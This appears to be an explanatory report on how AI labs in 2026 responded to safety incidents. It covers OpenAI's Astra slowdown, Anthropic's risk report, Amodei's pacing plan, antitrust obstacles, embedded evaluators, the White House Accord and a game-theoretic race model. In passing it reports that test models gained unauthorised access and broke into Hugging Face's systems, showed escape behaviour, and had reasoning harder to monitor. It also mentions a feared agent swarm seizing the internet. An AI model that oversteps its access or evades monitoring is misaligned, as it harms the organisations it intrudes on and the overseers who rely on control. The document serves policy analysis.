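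Competition may even have encouraged the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without one. Several senior safety staff had already left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. If he is right, a lab that competes for researchers can fall behind by being careless as well as by being slow.

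### What rivals did

Anthropic did not follow. On 14 August, a week after the Astra announcement, it published a 186-page risk report and said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described in the report. It also revealed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report was probably not a reply to OpenAI, since Anthropic's policy allows such reports to describe its models as they were up to 30 days earlier.

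Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access during testing after the company accidentally connected them to the internet. Mowshowitz, reviewing the company's report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), welcomed Anthropic's openness but found some of the disclosures alarming.

When OpenAI paused in August, the company that stood to get ahead was Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the more cautious of the two. The usual worry is that a pause will put the less cautious company ahead. Anthropic's policy did not require it to match the pause, because its commitment to match rivals' safety applies only when every relevant competitor has strong measures, and one company's slowdown falls well short of that.

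Meta reported similar escape behaviour in its own testing, but neither Meta nor Google appears to have announced a matching pause. Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment had both signed a public statement on pacing in July. Its signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

OpenAI's example did not persuade the US administration to support a pause either. OpenAI had told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, but in September Bessent was still saying that the United States could not pause because China would not.

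### Whether OpenAI lost ground

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after announcing that it was slowing work on the model. It limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on most of the benchmarks OpenAI published, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026). These results are weak evidence of OpenAI's competitive position, because the comparisons were its own and Google uses the Flash name for its lighter models. A few days after the launch, however, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous questions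 in mathematics. A lab that had fallen far behind would be unlikely to do that.

The weeks of extra work did not solve every safety problem. Patience also reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor for misalignment, which weakens one of the safeguards OpenAI had just expanded.

OpenAI made a clearer sacrifice later. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

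Judging by release dates, OpenAI gave up a few weeks in August and an October launch, but still had a new leading model on sale by the end of November. Independent scores can't show whether it lost ground in research, because outside testers can usually score only the models that labs let them use. Government action also complicates the comparison, because it had slowed both OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in the summer. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

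OpenAI's experience is good evidence that a leading lab can stop part of its training for two weeks and stay near the front. It is much weaker evidence about a lab that stops all frontier training for six months, the kind of pause the argument about ceding ground mainly concerns. The August slowdown also gave rivals little to copy, because OpenAI didn't ask them to stop or offer them a way to check that it had stopped.

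Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the slowdown as a possible guide for other labs, which could take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of pausing for a fixed period. Freedman was less sure that they would take long enough. He expected that to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a lab to verify alignment internally.

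## Slowing together: what the labs agreed and what stood in the way

Leading labs had offered to slow down together before the breach at Hugging Face became public on 21 July 2026. In January, Hassabis and Amodei had each said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, but neither had a way to get them all to join. On 14 July, Hassabis proposed one, a US standards body that could test advanced models and coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

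Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that Hassabis modelled the proposed watchdog on FINRA, the private, industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Labs would begin by voluntarily sharing their models up to 30 days before release, so that the watchdog could test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. If the tests proved reliable, every frontier model, including foreign and open-source ones, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis described current cyber risks as "warning shots" and hoped to have the watchdog running before the end of the year.

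Tests just before release can slow a race only to a limited extent, because a lab can use a model internally for months before selling it, including to help build the next one. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype, so a test just before release would have come too late to prevent the breach.

On 28 July, a week after the news broke, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Staff at rival companies were now publicly asking for the same thing, and because those companies compete hard for researchers, they had some reason to take the request seriously.

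### Amodei's September plan

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good plan for using the extra time. Models then had little ability to act coherently as agents or deceive people. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models go wrong in ways researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

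Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the breach at Hugging Face. Amodei argues that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

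He also warns against dismissing the breach as one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he wants every frontier lab to act as if the breach had happened to it. At least in public, he does not treat a rival's incident as a sign that his own lab is safer, the belief that speeds up the race in Tan's model.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

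1. Each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Labs in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

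Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for its rivals. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and copy each other's good practices. He adds in his November essay that the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field.

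That concession troubles Mowshowitz (2026), who argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. Mowshowitz believes that even the best current safety practice is badly inadequate. If so, improving it a little does not justify going faster.

In the second step, Amodei says, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow by more, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The leader in the 2016 race model faces a similar limit. Coordination among democracies therefore might not provide the year or two that Amodei wants. If the lead is shorter than that, China has to make up the rest by slowing down too, either by agreement or because it can't get enough chips.

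### The replies from rival labs

The replies all came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, but didn't promise evaluators or a slower pace. Hassabis replied in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. He didn't say which details, or whether Google DeepMind would accept evaluators in the meantime.

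Altman went furthest. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier, and he called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea, adding that "we will do the same". He did not give a starting date, name the evaluators, or say how much OpenAI would slow down.

Altman's promise came two and a half hours after Amodei's, which is good evidence that one lab's commitment can lead a rival to make one too. But evaluators do little to set a lab back against its rivals. None of the four men offered a figure for a slower pace, a trigger for slowing down or a way to decide when a slowdown should end.

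### What antitrust law allows

An agreement to slow down could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", whatever the reasons for them, such as agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause has the same form, since rivals would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

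The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk. If the labs sign a formal agreement, a court might condemn it per se. In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products.

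To work, a pause needs commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, but these also help a plaintiff prove an agreement exists. Courts might also reject safety as a defence. The US Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a lab's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

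The simplest solution would be a law requiring labs to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a legal mandate isn't a conspiracy. Felstead considers such a law unlikely in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which share antitrust enforcement, could take a smaller step by explaining when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason.

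A general exemption has little support outside the industry. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for one "a ruse". Felstead also opposes a general exemption because rivals could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

Antitrust law helps explain why the labs didn't sign a joint limit in September, but it doesn't explain why none of them announced a limit of its own, since each is free to slow down without consulting the others.

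### Checking that rivals comply

A shared limit would also need policing. If all labs slow down equally, none loses its place, but as Gan notes, a lab that secretly speeds up still improves its chance of winning. Amodei's answer is to embed evaluators in the labs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, labs can sustain a joint slowdown more easily when they see a rival's unreleased work sooner.

Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work at neighbouring desks, they will eventually apply to join Anthropic. If the AI industry's funders pay them competitive salaries, they will depend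 on the companies they assess. He expects the arrangement to resemble the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more than modern bank supervision.

These are good objections to relying on evaluators alone, but they are weaker against Amodei's full proposal, because he also wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier lab. Even evaluators whom a lab can dismiss might expose a broken promise before they leave, and dismissing them would alert rivals. But evaluators can verify a limit on speed only if the lab has agreed to one.

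### China

Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. On the day Amodei's essay came out, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, promoted the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up.

Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on chips. The controls are supposed to protect the American lead, and a longer lead would give US labs more room to slow down. But the controls may also make China less willing to cooperate, and they don't show either side what the other is building.

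Amodei welcomed the one modest step taken by November, a hotline the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help both governments recognise when an incident was an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country's labs may train.

### Investors

Slowing down is hard to reconcile with the sums labs are raising. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for a stock market listing, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it wasn't enough to make him delay the listing.

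Altman delayed OpenAI's public offering, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better in private hands. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Private investors expect a return too, so the delay spared OpenAI the scrutiny of public markets but did not remove the pressure to grow.

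Amodei replies that coordinated pacing would let labs make time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. This is plausible when a lab is compared with its rivals, because a rule that slows every lab leaves their ranking unchanged. It is less reassuring to investors who paid for rapid growth, since the whole industry would reach its next products later.

### Distrust of the labs' motives

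Late on the day Amodei's essay was published, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the plan would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning companies' attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit. He made the same charge against Amodei's November proposals, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

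The challenge is partly unfair, because a company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to act alone. But labs can take some steps alone with little sacrifice, as Anthropic did with its commitment to evaluators. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August had already shown that a leading lab could do more than that.

Karpf argues that Amodei favours rules that would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has, and that an industry should not design its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. He therefore wants the government to enforce the rules and hold companies liable for harm. Sacks wants the companies to act without new rules, so a plan that satisfied one of them would probably confirm the other's fears.

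The labs also had a political reason to speak up. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety ahead of growth may have been their only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, with midterm elections 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders pushing for a forced pause.

Some of what Amodei proposed in November would be awkward for Anthropic as well as its rivals. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted convenient rules would be unlikely to ask for either.

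### From promises to commitments

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training as well as deployment
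- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that clause with the test incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. To that extent, the incidents produced a joint response. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and has no penalties. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

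Basu notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems. An internal safety team would not have helped much if executives ignored it, so the auditors and the board committee matter a good deal.

The Accord now has deadlines. The White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

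Amodei's November essay is the most specific proposal on speed. He outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Four such waits would total 8 to 12 months, though a lab would lose less time if it used them for other research. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

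| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | At work at Anthropic; promised by Altman at OpenAI | No |
| White House Accord | Signed by six companies, without penalties | No |
| US–China hotline | Established by the White House | No |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | Yes, if it used its power to coordinate a slowdown |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait | Proposal for legislation | Yes |

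The labs therefore had no shared limit on speed more than four months after the breach became public, though they had agreed on how to check their safety controls.

### What audits alone would achieve

Gan used a model of three labs to examine whether the Accord could slow a race indirectly. Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the final value of all three. Otherwise, the labs compete for a prize worth half the industry's value, and a lab that finishes a year before a rival is about 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win it.

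The main inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, AI progress at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and sets the strength of competition to match that share.

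Suppose one of three labs considers waiting one more month on its own. The wait itself lowers its expected payoff by 0.25%, and its worse odds of winning the prize lower it by another 2.5%. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if the lab expects its own slowdown to raise the chance of survival by at least 2.75% in relative terms. Because the lab controls only a third of the industry's danger, its slowdown would have that effect only if a joint delay raised survival by about three times as much, or 8.3%. If all three labs delay together, their odds of winning don't change, so the month is worthwhile if it raises survival by at least 0.25%.

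In Gan's calculations, a common rule on speed, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The Accord lets each lab choose its own speed, so the race still takes 18 months. If audits led every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall to about 54%, but the labs would also respond to the extra safety by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

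If one lab alone slows to the jointly best pace, it achieves 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring. Its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

The inputs are illustrative, and the 69 months depend on labs spending just 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is practically a halt. If a common rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, which is closer to what Amodei has in mind, the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75% at full speed to 47%. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead, a common rule with no limit on the delay would lower it to about 4%.

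Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, so its results don't show whether US labs could slow down for even a year without being overtaken. The model may also understate how well voluntary agreements can work. Its labs choose one speed for the whole period, so they can't speed up again to punish a lab that cheats, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.
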